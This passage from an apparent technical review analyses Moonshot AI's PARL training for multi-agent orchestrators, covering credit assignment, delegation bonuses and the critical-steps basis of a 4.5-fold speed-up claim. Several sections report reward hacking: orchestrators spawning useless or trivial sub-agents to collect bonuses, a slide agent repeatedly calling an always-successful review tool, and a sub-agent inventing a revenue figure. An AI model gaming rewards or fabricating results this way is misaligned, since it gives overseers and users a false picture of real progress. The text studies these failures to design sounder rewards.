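Freezing the sub-agents does less harm when they are already good at their work. K2.5 learned to search and use tools through other training, so PARL's sub-agents already had these skills. Freezing them only prevented them from getting better at working in this particular team.

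### Training both roles together

*WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took the approach that Moonshot avoided, training a single 4-billion-parameter model to act as both orchestrator and sub-agent. The orchestrator's only tool launches up to ten sub-agents at a time, for up to ten rounds. The sub-agents search for information and read pages.

The researchers generated 20,000 table-filling tasks for training and mixed them with ordinary questions. They gave every agent in a rollout the same advantage, based on how the rollout's reward compared with those of other rollouts for the same task, without trying to work out which agent had helped. To keep large teams from dominating the update, they averaged over the agents in each rollout. This also made the orchestrator less likely to keep creating sub-agents that didn't improve the answer.

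They tested the model on WideSearch with item-level F1, which combines how many of the required table entries a system found with how many of its entries were right:

| System, all built on the same 4-billion-parameter model | Item-level F1 |
|---|---|
| One agent, no extra training | 20.1% |
| One agent, trained | 28.1% |
| Orchestrator and sub-agents, no extra training | 31.2% |
| Orchestrator and sub-agents, trained together | 40.0% |

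Joint training added 8.8 points to the score of a team that already worked in parallel. The training didn't collapse, even with the crudest way of sharing credit among the agents. The final system still produced a completely correct table in only 0.4% of attempts.

In another experiment, more relevant to frozen sub-agents, Xu and colleagues used the trained model as either the orchestrator or the sub-agents and kept the original model in the other role. The trained model raised item-level F1 by a similar amount in either role, and using it in both gave the best result. When the researchers counted only complete rows, trained sub-agents helped more than a trained orchestrator.

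This suggests that updating only the orchestrator can miss a large part of the possible gain, but it doesn't show how much PARL missed. The orchestrator in this experiment learned alongside improving sub-agents, so orchestrator-only training would have produced a different one. A 4-billion-parameter model also has far more to learn about searching than K2.5 does.

Xu and colleagues report difficulties that support Moonshot's caution. Their shared reward can't distinguish a bad plan from a badly executed one. Training became severely unstable when they let sub-agents create more sub-agents, so they turned that option off. Even with such a small model, training took about 3,000 GPU hours. Generating rollouts took up nearly 90% of the time in each training step, mainly because the system had to wait for the slowest ones.

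### Giving sub-agents fairer credit

A developer can also let the sub-agents learn without giving them all the same credit. Wu and colleagues do this with LEAD-RL, which trains one model as both orchestrator and sub-agent. During training, a separate judge model labels each sub-agent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. The judge is given the correct answer, the sub-agent's assignment and the evidence that sub-agent found, but not the team's final answer. If the judge's confidence in a helpful or harmful label is below 0.8, the report counts as neutral.

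The label $c$ then determines how much of the team's advantage $A$ reaches the sub-agent:

$$g(c,A)=\begin{cases}\max(A,0) & \text{if } c=+1 \text{ (helpful)}\\ A & \text{if } c=0 \text{ (neutral)}\\ \min(A,0) & \text{if } c=-1 \text{ (harmful)}\end{cases}$$

The sub-agent that invented a revenue figure was part of a successful run with an advantage of 0.8. Because its report is harmful, it receives the smaller of 0.8 and 0, which is 0, so training doesn't reinforce the invention. A helpful sub-agent in a failed run with an advantage of −0.6 also receives 0, so training doesn't punish it. The rule only blocks misplaced credit and blame, and it never rewards a sub-agent for good work in a failed run.

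Wu and colleagues compared several training methods, all starting from the same model, which had already been trained on example runs. Their BrowseComp results are the closest published test of Moonshot's choice. Training only the orchestrator made the system less accurate than the starting model, as did training both roles with shared credit. LEAD-RL reached 73.49% accuracy, 2.49 points above shared credit, and it needed 24.5% fewer steps on the slowest path through a run.

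Joint training did poorly with shared credit and better once the researchers filtered the credit. This supports Moonshot's diagnosis, but the poor result for training only the orchestrator counts against its remedy of freezing the sub-agents. Wu and colleagues didn't reproduce PARL, however. They used different models and their own software, and their reward depended only on the final answer, without Moonshot's temporary terms for delegation. An orchestrator with frozen sub-agents may need those terms to discover good ways of dividing a task.

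LEAD-RL has its own drawbacks. It needs a reference answer for each training question, and the judge has to assess every report, so eight rollouts with 100 sub-agents each would require 800 judgements for one question. The judge also estimates whether a report was useful as evidence but doesn't measure its effect on the final answer.

*Visual Parallel Search* (2026) describes a compromise for finding details in large images. The orchestrator divides an image into tiles and learns from the success of the whole search, while the sub-agents learn from their results on individual tiles. Training ignores what the sub-agents write during the full search, because the team's result depends too much on the other agents' reports and the orchestrator's later decisions to be a reliable measure of one sub-agent's work. This method works when a developer can score a small piece of the work separately,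 which is easier for a tile than for one part of an open-ended investigation.

### What Moonshot did not disclose

Zhang, who surveyed public work up to May 2026, considers PARL the clearest example of a trained orchestrator. Training only the orchestrator is the cheapest and most common approach among the methods Zhang reviewed. Zhang writes that PARL moved to joint training after the frozen stage, but Moonshot's technical report doesn't describe joint training. It describes a change from small frozen sub-agents to larger ones.

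Zhang concludes that Moonshot released too little about its optimiser, data and ablations for others to reproduce PARL. The optimiser is the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, and an ablation removes or changes one part of a method to measure its effect. Moonshot names its optimiser, MuonClip, and prints the objective, but it doesn't give the values of $K$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\tau$, and it hasn't released the training tasks.

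The most important missing ablation is one that trains the sub-agents along with the orchestrator. Moonshot says freezing the sub-agents led to "more robust convergence", meaning training settled more reliably on a good result. But it published no run in which K2.5's sub-agents were also trained, so outsiders can't check how much stability freezing added or how much skill it kept the sub-agents from gaining.

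## The reward that teaches the orchestrator to delegate

PARL reinforces the rollouts that score above the average for their task, so what the orchestrator learns depends on how Moonshot scores them. Moonshot AI adds up three terms:

$$r_{\text{PARL}}(x,y)=\lambda_1\cdot r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2\cdot r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}(x,y)$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures the quality of the solution $y$ to the task $x$. For a table of companies, it might be the accuracy of the entries. The other two terms are bonuses for how the orchestrator worked. It earns $r_{\text{parallel}}$ for creating sub-agents and $r_{\text{finish}}$ for the share of assigned subtasks that the sub-agents finish. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each bonus counts. Moonshot lowers both weights to zero over training, so by the end the reward depends only on the quality of the solution.

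### Serial collapse

Without the bonuses, an orchestrator might never learn to delegate. Its first attempts will probably have overlapping subtasks and vague assignments, and may score worse than searching alone. If they do, training makes delegation less likely, which leaves the orchestrator with fewer chances to get better at it. In the end it does everything itself, one step after another, which Moonshot calls serial collapse.

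Serial collapse is a local optimum, meaning that every small change lowers the score even though a larger change would raise it. Suppose an orchestrator scores 0.5 alone, 0.35 when it delegates badly and 0.8 when it delegates well. Training changes its behaviour gradually, so its score has to drop to 0.35 before it can reach 0.8.

Comparing rollouts makes the problem worse. If all $K$ attempts at a task are sequential, comparing them gives no information about delegation. The attempts may still get different scores, but the orchestrator only learns from those differences how to search better alone, which raises the score that delegation has to beat.

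*Explorer-Zero* (2026), a study of self-play training, gives a formula for a similar problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the reward is all or nothing, the chance that all $K$ attempts get the same reward is:

$$p^K+(1-p)^K$$

If $p$ is the probability that an attempt delegates, the second part also gives the probability that none do. With eight attempts per task, an orchestrator that delegates in 1% of its attempts produces a group with no delegation 92% of the time. More attempts would help, but the number needed grows in inverse proportion to $p$, and each swarm rollout takes a lot of compute.

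The $r_{\text{parallel}}$ bonus raises the reward of the rare rollouts that delegate, but it can't produce the first one. If every rollout in a group is sequential, they all get a bonus of zero, so the bonus doesn't change how they compare with each other. The first delegations have to come from something else, such as the hint in the description of `assign_task` or examples in earlier training. Moonshot doesn't say whether K2.5 had seen example swarm runs before PARL began.

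Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, found that such examples can be essential. They trained a 4-billion-parameter orchestrator, ParaManager, with a reward that included a bonus for parallel calls. When they skipped the initial training on example runs, the orchestrator stopped using tools and answered directly. They attribute this to badly formatted calls, which failed and gave the model little useful feedback. K2.5 was already good at calling tools, so it was probably at less risk of abandoning them.

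### Spurious parallelism

A bonus for creating sub-agents can also teach the orchestrator to create them for no good reason. It might launch 50 sub-agents with nearly identical tasks, or ask them for things that no sub-agent could find. The bonus could more than offset the reward lost by giving a poor answer. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer intended.

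Moonshot added $r_{\text{finish}}$ to prevent this. If 50 sub-agents receive impossible or badly defined assignments, few of them will finish, and the orchestrator loses most of this second bonus. To earn both bonuses, it has to create sub-agents and give them work they can complete.

### An example with invented scores

Suppose the orchestrator attempts the same task three times. In the first attempt, it works alone. In the second, it launches many sub-agents with useless assignments. In the third, it divides the task sensibly but merges the results badly because it lacks practice. The scores and weights below are invented, since Moonshot hasn't published its own.

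| Attempt | $r_{\text{parallel}}$ | $r_{\text{finish}}$ | $r_{\text{perf}}$ | Total with $\lambda_1=0.4$, $\lambda_2=0$ | Total with both weights at 0.4 | Total with both weights at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** |
| Spurious | 1 | 0.1 | 0.20 | **0.60** | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Real division | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.55 | **0.91** | 0.35 |

With only the bonus for creating sub-agents, the spurious attempt scores highest, even though its answer is the worst. With the finish bonus added, the attempt that really divides the work scores well above the others, because nearly all of its sub-agents completed their work. With no bonuses, the sequential attempt scores highest, so training discourages delegation.

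The bonuses matter even when delegation is rare. Suppose seven of eight attempts are sequential and score 0.5 each, and the eighth is the real division. Without bonuses, the eighth attempt scores 0.13 below the average, so training makes it less likely. With both bonus weights at 0.4, it scores 0.36 above the average, so training strongly reinforces it.

### Why the weights fall to zero

If Moonshot kept the weights at 0.4, the orchestrator would learn to delegate even when that made the answer worse. In the example, really dividing the task but getting a completely wrong answer would still earn a total reward of 0.56, more than the 0.50 for working alone.

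Removing the bonuses all at once could bring back serial collapse. Without them, the real division earns only its $r_{\text{perf}}$ of 0.35, which is less than the sequential attempt's 0.5. Training would still favor the real division only if practice had already raised its $r_{\text{perf}}$ above 0.5.

Lowering the weights gradually gives the orchestrator time to improve. If both weights equal $\lambda$ and the bonus scores stay the same, the real division beats the sequential attempt when:

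$$r_{\text{perf}}>0.5-1.4\lambda$$

At a weight of 0.4, any answer is good enough. At 0.2, $r_{\text{perf}}$ has to exceed 0.22, at 0.1 it has to exceed 0.36, and at zero it has to exceed 0.5. The lower the weight, the better the answer has to be to justify delegating. On tasks where the answers never get that good, the orchestrator should go back to working alone. Moonshot AI describes this as encouraging parallelism early in training and gradually shifting the focus to task success.

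Of the methods Zhang surveyed, PARL most clearly reflects the idea that bonuses for delegation should be temporary. Zhang found no theory of how fast to lower them, and suggests basing the schedule on a measurable sign of progress instead of the number of training steps. In the example, that sign could be the gap in $r_{\text{perf}}$ between delegated and sequential attempts at the same task.

A slow schedule doesn't guarantee success. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports on agents trained on simulated household tasks with an extra reward for their predictions. In several runs, the agents eventually failed every attempt at every task. Because all attempts then scored the same on the task, only the extra reward drove the updates. One of these runs had used a slow schedule to lower the weight of the extra reward.

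PARL could have the same problem on its hardest tasks. If every attempt gets an $r_{\text{perf}}$ of zero, the attempts differ only in their bonuses, so the orchestrator learns from the bonuses alone, even if their weights are small. Partial credit makes this less likely, since eight half-filled tables will rarely be equally good. The risk is higher for questions with a single right answer.

Lowering the weights to zero also doesn't undo every behavior the bonuses reinforced. If 50 sub-agents produce as good an answer as ten, $r_{\text{perf}}$ is the same, so it doesn't train the orchestrator to use fewer. Moonshot's limit on steps doesn't help much either, because it counts only the steps of the longest-running sub-agent in each group.

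K2.5's behaviour in SwarmBench may be an example of this, since it ran the most sub-agents at once without saving the most time. But Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B also ran far more sub-agents at once than most of the other models. Gao and colleagues also didn't let the orchestrator use tools itself, which pushed every model to delegate. Their results therefore don't show that PARL's bonuses caused K2.5 to run so many sub-agents at once.

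### Subtasks that finish without being useful

The finish bonus also has a weakness, because the easiest way to finish subtasks is to make them trivial. An orchestrator could ask 50 sub-agents to open a company's home page and report its title. They would all finish, but their answers would be almost worthless. If this attempt scores 1 on both bonuses and 0.2 on $r_{\text{perf}}$, its total with both weights at 0.4 is 1.0, higher than the 0.91 for the real division.

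Lowering the weights also helps here. With the same scores, the real division overtakes the trivial one when the weights fall below 0.25 and stays ahead of the sequential attempt until they reach about 0.11. Between those values, the real division scores highest, as Moonshot would want. Different scores could narrow or eliminate this range, so the schedule for lowering the weights matters a great deal.

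Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, tested this kind of hack directly. They train agents that can create sub-agents, which can create their own in turn. Each agent's reward is its own success $s$ plus a bonus based on the success of the $n$ sub-agents it created:

$$R=s+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i$$

The bonus depends on the sub-agents' success rate, so creating more of them doesn't increase it. The researchers compared it with a bonus based on the number of successful sub-agents, in a game where agents craft items from ingredients. They set $\lambda$ to 0.4 for both. With the count-based bonus, three successful sub-agents add 1.2 to the reward, more than the agent gets for completing its own task.

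With the bonus for the number of sub-agents, agents launched more and more of them on easy, unnecessary subtasks. Training steps took longer and longer, and the success rate fell sharply after step 40. Training stayed stable with the bonus for the success rate, but the test lasted only 50 steps, so it doesn't show whether agents would eventually have found a way to exploit that bonus too.

This is the best evidence that the weakness in $r_{\text{finish}}$ is real. The unnecessary subtasks in the crafting game were easy enough for sub-agents to complete, so a bonus for finishing would have rewarded them too. How vulnerable PARL is to this problem depends on $r_{\text{parallel}}$. If that term keeps rising with the number of sub-agents, it creates the same incentive as the bonus that failed, at least until Moonshot lowers its weight.

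A finished subtask can also be wrong. A sub-agent can finish by returning a made-up revenue figure, and a careful one that runs out of steps may not count as finished. The sub-agents can't learn to exploit this because Moonshot freezes them, but the orchestrator could learn to write assignments that end quickly, such as "Give your best estimate after one search." In the crafting game, Gandhi and colleagues avoid this problem by checking whether each subtask succeeded. For web research and long documents, they have to rely on another model's judgement.

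*Learning to Present* (2026) describes a simpler case with a single agent that makes slides. The agent earned a bonus of 0.01 for each successful step, and its slide-review tool always reported success. The agent learned to call that tool repeatedly instead of making a presentation. Meanwhile, the average reward rose from −1.0 toward zero, so training appeared to be going well.

Moonshot's graph of PARL training could mislead in the same way if it plots reward rather than accuracy, because empty delegation could raise a total that includes the bonuses even though it couldn't raise accuracy by itself.

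### How other developers encourage delegation

Xu and colleagues gave WideSeek-R1 no bonus for delegating and rewarded it mainly for correct answers, partly to prevent reward hacking. Its orchestrator has no search tools, so it must delegate whenever it needs information from the web. This design rules out the usual form of serial collapse, but it doesn't suit a product like Agent Swarm, where the orchestrator should handle simple requests alone.

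Gandhi and colleagues used the bonus only where they thought the model needed it. They set $\lambda$ to 0.4 for questions about very long transcripts, to get delegation started, and to zero for their main crafting and web research experiments, where the agents still learned to delegate well. On web research, the trained system answered 40% of 50 test questions, compared with 24% for a trained single agent. A bonus is therefore unnecessary when a model already delegates often enough for training to reinforce it. Moonshot hasn't published how often K2.5 delegated before PARL.

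Another option is to cap the bonus. ParaManager earns it by averaging at least 1.25 calls per round, whether to sub-agents or ordinary tools, and gets nothing extra for making more. The bonus is worth at most 0.5, compared with 1 for a correct answer. Yuan and colleagues also reward short runs and cheap tools. The parallel system averaged 70.5% across eight benchmarks, four points more than a version restricted to one call at a time. That comparison shows the value of working in parallel, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus or the cap.

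*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to plan groups of tool calls that run in parallel, without sub-agents. Part of the agent's bonus is a reward for plans that respect the dependencies between tools. *ParaAgent* multiplies this reward by the score of the final answer, so a plan that leads to a wrong answer earns nothing from it.

The same rule would work well in the invented example. Multiplying both bonuses by $r_{\text{perf}}$, with the weights still at 0.4, gives these totals:

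| Attempt | Original total | Total with bonuses multiplied by $r_{\text{perf}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spurious | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Trivial subtasks | **1.00** | 0.36 |
| Real division | 0.91 | **0.55** |

Real division of the task now earns the highest reward, and neither hack helps. However, the rule removes the bonus when the orchestrator fails, so it doesn't encourage delegation on tasks where every early attempt at it scores zero. Moonshot's bonuses still do, but they risk rewarding useless activity.

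Adding the rewards together can also cause problems. If both weights in the example were 0.15, the sequential attempt and the one with trivial subtasks would each total 0.5, so training would treat a decent answer and useless sub-agents as equally good. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) describes another method for training orchestrators, which scales separate rewards for performance, cost and completeness individually before combining them. Adding up the raw rewards before scaling them lowered performance by 1.3 to 2.0 points.

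In the same experiments, removing the reward for low cost barely affected performance but increased token use by 24% to 82%. PARL's formula has no term for cost. Moonshot uses a reward for saving tokens elsewhere in K2.5's training, but doesn't say whether it applied that reward to the swarm.

### What is missing from the formula

Moonshot hasn't published the values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ or the schedule for lowering them, and it doesn't say whether both fall at the same rate. If the finish bonus disappeared first, the spurious attempt would earn the highest reward for a while.

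The definition of $r_{\text{parallel}}$ is also unclear. Zhang describes it as a reward for real speedup over working sequentially, while Moonshot calls it an "instantiation reward" and says it encourages the creation of sub-agents. A reward for speedup would be much harder to exploit, because launching 50 idle sub-agents wouldn't make a run faster. Moonshot's wording and its concern about spurious parallelism both fit a reward for creating sub-agents better.

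Moonshot published no training run with either bonus removed or with the bonus weights held constant. It names serial collapse and spurious parallelism as problems but doesn't report how often they occurred. Experiments by Gandhi and colleagues show that a badly chosen bonus can ruin training, so Moonshot's precautions are reasonable. Without such comparisons for K2.5, the model might have learned to delegate even without the bonuses, or it might have learned mainly because of a limit on steps and suitable training tasks.

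## Critical steps and the claim of a 4.5-fold speed-up

Moonshot AI limits each run by its critical steps, the steps on the slowest path through the run. A limit on the total steps taken by all agents wouldn't push the orchestrator to delegate, because a hundred agents taking one step each would count the same as one agent taking a hundred, even though they can finish much sooner. Moonshot AI's claim that a swarm finishes up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent seems to be based on critical steps too.

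### How to count critical steps

The count follows the stages of a run. In stage $t$, the orchestrator takes $a_t$ steps, usually one, and may launch a group of sub-agents. Sub-agent $i$ in that group takes $b_{t,i}$ steps. Over $T$ stages, the total is:

$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(a_t+\max_i b_{t,i}\big)$$

In each group of sub-agents, only the one with the most steps adds to the total. If the orchestrator uses a tool itself and launches no sub-agents, the second term is zero.

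Suppose a user wants the same facts about 40 companies, and each company takes five steps to research. One agent needs 200 steps. An orchestrator can instead spend one step creating a reusable "company researcher" and one step launching 40 copies of it. The copies take their five steps at the same time, and the orchestrator writes the answer in one more step:

$$1+(1+5)+1=8$$

The swarm needs 25 times fewer critical steps than the single agent. Small changes to the run can affect the critical steps and the total number of steps very differently:

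| Run | Critical steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|
| 40 sub-agents take five steps each | 8 | 203 |
| One of the 40 needs 25 steps | 28 | 223 |
| The orchestrator launches two groups of 20, one after the other | 14 | 204 |
| 40 extra sub-agents repeat the same work | 8 | 403 |

One difficult company more than triples the critical steps, and the other 39 sub-agents sit idle until the one researching it finishes. If the orchestrator can split that company's 25 steps evenly among five sub-agents, the total falls back to 8. Launching the sub-agents in two groups, one after the other, needlessly adds six steps, since the companies don't depend on each other. To keep the count low, the orchestrator therefore has to divide work evenly and start independent subtasks together.

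The 40 duplicates double the amount of research without changing the number of critical steps. Moonshot correctly says that excessive subtasks bring "little benefit" under this measure, but they carry no penalty either. The measure also excludes token use, monetary cost and answer quality.

Wu and colleagues use nearly the same count to evaluate their own system, LEAD-RL. They also divide total steps by critical steps and call the result "idealized speedup". In the example, this ratio is about 25 without the duplicates and about 50 with them, although the user waits just as long for the same table. Because redundant sub-agents can inflate the ratio, the researchers interpret it alongside accuracy, critical steps and total tokens.

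### The idea from parallel computing

Critical steps are modelled on the critical path, which computer scientists use to analyse programs that run on several processors. The critical path is a program's longest chain of work in which each part needs the result of the one before. Adding processors can spread out a program's total work, but it can't shorten this chain.

Moonshot AI explains the idea with a house renovation in which the tiler, carpenter, electrician and plumber all start together, and the slowest of them determines when the house is ready. In a real house, the electrician also has to run cables through a wall before the tiler covers it. Those jobs have to happen in that order, so hiring more tilers won't get the cables in sooner.

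If $T_1$ is the total work and $T_\infty$ is the length of the longest chain, then the time on $n$ equally fast workers has a lower limit:

$$T_n\geq\max\left(\frac{T_1}{n},\,T_\infty\right)$$

The swarm in the example has 203 steps of work, and its longest chain is 8 steps. However many sub-agents share the work, they can't finish it more than about 25 times faster than a single worker taking the same 203 steps.

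Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives a similar limit. If a share $s$ of a job can't be split, and the rest divides perfectly among $n$ workers, the speed-up is:

$$\frac{1}{s+\frac{1-s}{n}}$$

With $s$ at 10%, a hundred workers finish about nine times faster, and no number of workers can reach ten.

*AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) describes a system that spends about 28 seconds interpreting a request and writing search queries, then scores research papers at about 25 seconds each, with up to five workers at once. Parallel work saves no time on a single paper. For five papers, it cuts the estimated time from 155 seconds to 53. The speed-up is 2.9-fold rather than five-fold because the first 28 seconds, 18% of the sequential time, are not split among the workers. Larger batches reach an estimated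 4.3-fold because the opening stage is a smaller share of the job. These estimates leave out time spent in queues and delays from rate limits.

If 22% of a job can't be split, Amdahl's formula limits the speed-up to about 4.5-fold, however many sub-agents are used. Uneven subtasks and other delays also reduce the gain, so the indivisible part of K2.5's searches may have been smaller than that.

Working in stages can make a run longer than its chain of dependent work requires. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) represents a run as a graph, in which arrows show which operations need the results of others. The critical path is the longest path $p$ through the graph, measured by the time $t(o)$ that each operation $o$ takes:

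$$T=\max_{p}\sum_{o\in p}t(o)$$

Suppose research on each of two companies has two parts, done in order. Company A's parts take 20 steps and then 5, and company B's take 5 and then 20, so each company takes 25 steps. If the orchestrator waits for both first parts to finish before it launches the second parts, each stage takes 20 steps, and the sub-agents take 40 from start to finish. Moonshot's formula correctly gives 40 for a swarm that works in stages. A system that launched company B's second part as soon as its first part finished would need only 25.

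### Critical steps as a limit on runs

During training, Moonshot AI limits critical steps instead of total steps. If the limit were 50 in the 40-company example, a single agent would leave three-quarters of the table empty, while the swarm would finish in eight steps. Critical steps therefore affect what the orchestrator learns even though they don't appear in the PARL reward. Moonshot AI's release post describes the limit as a "computational bottleneck" meant to make sequential work impractical.

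A limit on critical steps doesn't reward the orchestrator for speeding up once its runs are safely below the limit. With a limit of 50, runs of 8 and 28 critical steps earn the same $r_{\text{perf}}$ if their answers are equally good. Moonshot says the limit encourages the orchestrator to minimise total delay, but the limit would have to be so tight that only the fastest runs could finish. The company hasn't published the limit it used in training.

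*Parason* (2026) trains a model to divide its own reasoning into parallel branches, and puts delay directly into the reward by penalising answers with many tokens on the critical path. Correctness remains the main objective, but a correct answer earns more if its critical path is shorter. Counting tokens distinguishes short steps from long ones, which counting critical steps can't do, but it doesn't measure time spent waiting for a website.

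Wu and colleagues don't reward speed when training LEAD-RL. During training, accuracy on validation questions rose by 6.78 points, while the critical path, and so the time users wait, stayed about the same length.

For its published tests, Moonshot set separate limits for the orchestrator and for each sub-agent. On BrowseComp, where the orchestrator may take 15 steps and each sub-agent 100, the highest possible number of critical steps is:

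$$15\times(1+100)=1{,}515$$

A run would reach this ceiling only if every orchestrator step launched a group and the slowest sub-agent in each group used its whole allowance. Real runs must stay below it because the orchestrator needs at least one step to create a sub-agent. The ceiling is close to the 1,500 "coordinated steps" in the release post, but Moonshot doesn't connect the two numbers. The same calculation gives 10,100 for WideSearch and 5,100 for Moonshot's in-house test. Ceilings this high put little pressure on a swarm to finish quickly.

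Moonshot also describes a step in two slightly different ways. The critical-steps formula treats the launch of a whole group as one action, which usually counts as one step. The limits in the test settings are on the number of "tool invocations and environment interactions", which could mean that every `assign_task` call counts separately. Launching 40 sub-agents would then take 40 steps, well over the orchestrator's limit on BrowseComp. In the example, the total would rise from 8 to 47 steps, and the 25-fold advantage would shrink to about fourfold.

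### Where the 4.5-fold figure comes from

The claim comes from WideSearch. Moonshot chose a series of target scores, from an item-level F1 of 30% to one of 70%, and compared how long a single K2.5 agent and a swarm took to reach them. The results at the two ends of the range were:

| Target item-level F1 | Single agent's time | Swarm's time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | About 1.8 | About 0.6 | 3.0-fold |
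| 70% | Over 7 | About 1.6 | 4.5-fold |

The times are multiples of a baseline that Moonshot doesn't define, so readers can't convert them to minutes. The five speed-ups labelled on the graph are 3.0, 3.0, 3.2, 3.7 and 4.5 times, and Moonshot uses the largest in its headlines.

Comparing the systems at the same score is sensible, because a swarm that quickly returned half a table wouldn't reach the higher targets and so wouldn't look fast. Wu and colleagues' ratio could still make such a swarm look fast, since it compares a run only with its own total work.

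Moonshot calls the swarm's delay "near-constant", which is too generous. The swarm takes about 2.7 times as long to reach the highest target for table completeness as it does to reach the lowest, compared with roughly four times as long for the single agent.

#### Steps or minutes

Moonshot's release post and technical report give the speed-up in different units. According to the release post, the swarm reduces "the minimum critical steps" needed to reach a target by 3 to 4.5 times, which saves up to 4.5 times in time. The technical report gives the same range as a reduction in execution time and refers to "wall-clock" savings, meaning the time a user would wait. It doesn't explain how Moonshot timed the runs.

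Moonshot most likely counted critical steps and assumed that each one takes about the same time. The 4.5-fold figure would then be an estimate of the time saved, based on a measured difference in steps. If Moonshot did time the runs, publishing those times could settle the question.

#### Why the speed-up grows with the target

Moonshot says the saving grows with task complexity. But the graph varies the target score, which measures how much of the table is complete and correct, rather than the difficulty of the task.

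A more complete table requires more searching, which may give the swarm more work to divide and make its fixed overhead a smaller share of the total. AgentR's speed-up grows with the number of papers for the same reason.

The single agent may also slow down because it is near its limit. Its final score on WideSearch was 72.7%, so the last few points before the 70% target probably took many extra steps. The swarm finished at 79.0%, further above the target. At a target of 75%, which the single agent wouldn't reach on average, the speed-up would be infinite. The 4.5-fold figure therefore depends partly on the graph ending at 70%. Moonshot's data don't show how much of the increase comes from better use of parallel work and how much from the single agent's lower maximum score.

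### The 80% claim and other figures

Moonshot AI also claims in the release post that Agent Swarm cut total running time by 80% in "internal evaluations". It doesn't name the tasks, describe the single-agent comparison or give the number of runs.

An 80% cut is equivalent to a fivefold speed-up, slightly more than the maximum Moonshot claims elsewhere. To convert a speed-up $S$ into a percentage cut in time, we use:

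$$100\%\times\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)$$

A 4.5-fold speed-up cuts running time by 78%, and a threefold speed-up cuts it by 67%. Moonshot's post uses the 80% claim to introduce its benchmark graphs, so the number could be 78% rounded up. If it comes from separate tests, Moonshot hasn't published enough about them to judge the figure.

In its product post for K2.5, Moonshot AI left out the range and said that the swarm delivers better results "4.5x faster than sequential execution", without mentioning that this was the best result on one kind of task. Its help page gives the same 4.5-fold figure for K2.6, which can use 300 sub-agents instead of 100. The extra sub-agents may not have made the swarm faster, which can happen when a few slow subtasks determine the waiting time. But the page also repeats the 3-fold to 4.5-fold range in almost the same words as the K2.5 post, so Moonshot may have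 reused the old result.

The help page reports a much smaller gain on BrowseComp, where the swarm needed about 40% fewer critical steps than a single agent with basic context management. That is a 1.7-fold speed-up if steps take equal time. A smaller gain makes sense because BrowseComp questions often require following a trail of clues, and an agent can't follow the second clue until it has found the first. The result is uncertain because the page reports much lower accuracy on BrowseComp than the technical report does, so it may describe an earlier version of the system or a different set-up.

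### Why real gains are smaller than 25-fold

The 40-company example assumes that every company takes the same number of steps, every first search succeeds and the reports fit together without further work. The next table uses invented numbers and relaxes these assumptions one at a time, keeping each earlier change.

| Change to the example | Single agent's steps | Swarm's critical steps | Speed-up |
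|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 8 | 25.0-fold |
| The slowest company takes 20 steps, but all 40 still take 200 in total | 200 | 23 | 8.7-fold |
| Five companies need follow-up searches, with 30 steps in total and 10 for the slowest | 230 | 34 | 6.8-fold |
| The orchestrator spends eight more steps reconciling the reports | 230 | 42 | 5.5-fold |

Uneven subtasks reduce the speed-up the most. They don't affect the single agent's total time, because companies that take less time offset those that take more. In a swarm, the orchestrator has to wait for the slowest subagent, so finishing the other companies sooner doesn't save time.

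Follow-up searches require a second group of five sub-agents, which has to wait for the first group's reports. The new sub-agents share 30 steps of work but add 11 critical steps, including one for the launch. Capacity for 35 more sub-agents goes unused.

Merging adds work too. If the sub-agents used different definitions of revenue, the orchestrator has to check which figures are comparable. It does this alone, so every extra step delays the answer.

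With these changes, the speed-up is close to Moonshot's range, though this doesn't show that the same factors explain the results of its tests. Moonshot hasn't published the number of sub-agents in those runs, the length of each branch or the share of steps the orchestrator took.

#### Steps of unequal duration

Every step has the same weight in the critical-steps count, although a search may take a couple of seconds and reading a long document or running a program can take minutes. A run can therefore look well balanced even when one sub-agent takes far longer than the rest.

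Suppose each step in the original example takes six seconds, except for the five steps for one company, which take a minute each because it publishes its figures only in long scanned documents. The swarm still has eight critical steps, so counting steps gives a 25-fold speed-up. But the single agent takes 1,470 seconds and the swarm takes 318, so the speed-up in elapsed time is 4.6-fold.

Larger groups are more likely to contain a slow sub-agent. If each sub-agent has an independent 2% chance of getting stuck on an unresponsive website, the chance that at least one gets stuck is 55% in a group of 40 and 87% in a group of 100. In Moonshot's stage model, the orchestrator waits for the whole group instead of continuing without the missing report, which would avoid the delay.

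Sub-agents also compete for the same model servers and search tools. If the servers can't handle them all at once, some have to wait, so work counted as parallel is done partly in sequence. Wu and colleagues warn that their idealized speed-up ignores this competition, along with differences in tool speed and the time agents spend communicating.

Counting steps can also understate the benefit of a swarm. Language models usually generate text more slowly as their context grows. A sub-agent with a short context may therefore complete a step faster than a single agent that has already read fifty web pages. Only timed runs can show whether this makes up for the other delays.

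### Independent timings

Three outside tests give some evidence about the speed of parallel agents, but none timed Agent Swarm against a single K2.5 agent on the same tasks.

Gao and colleagues found that K2.5 ran the most sub-agents but did not save the most time. They measured time saved by "parallelism gain", which is the time a run would take if its parts ran in sequence, divided by the time it actually took. The measure uses execution time, so it reflects slow tools and long steps. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer sub-agents at once than K2.5, but its parallelism gain was at least as high.

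Parallelism gain compares a swarm's run with a sequential version of the same run, so duplicate work can raise it, as it raises Wu and colleagues' ratio. A single agent might avoid the duplicates and need much less time than the sequential version. The gain therefore doesn't show how much sooner a swarm finishes than a single agent.

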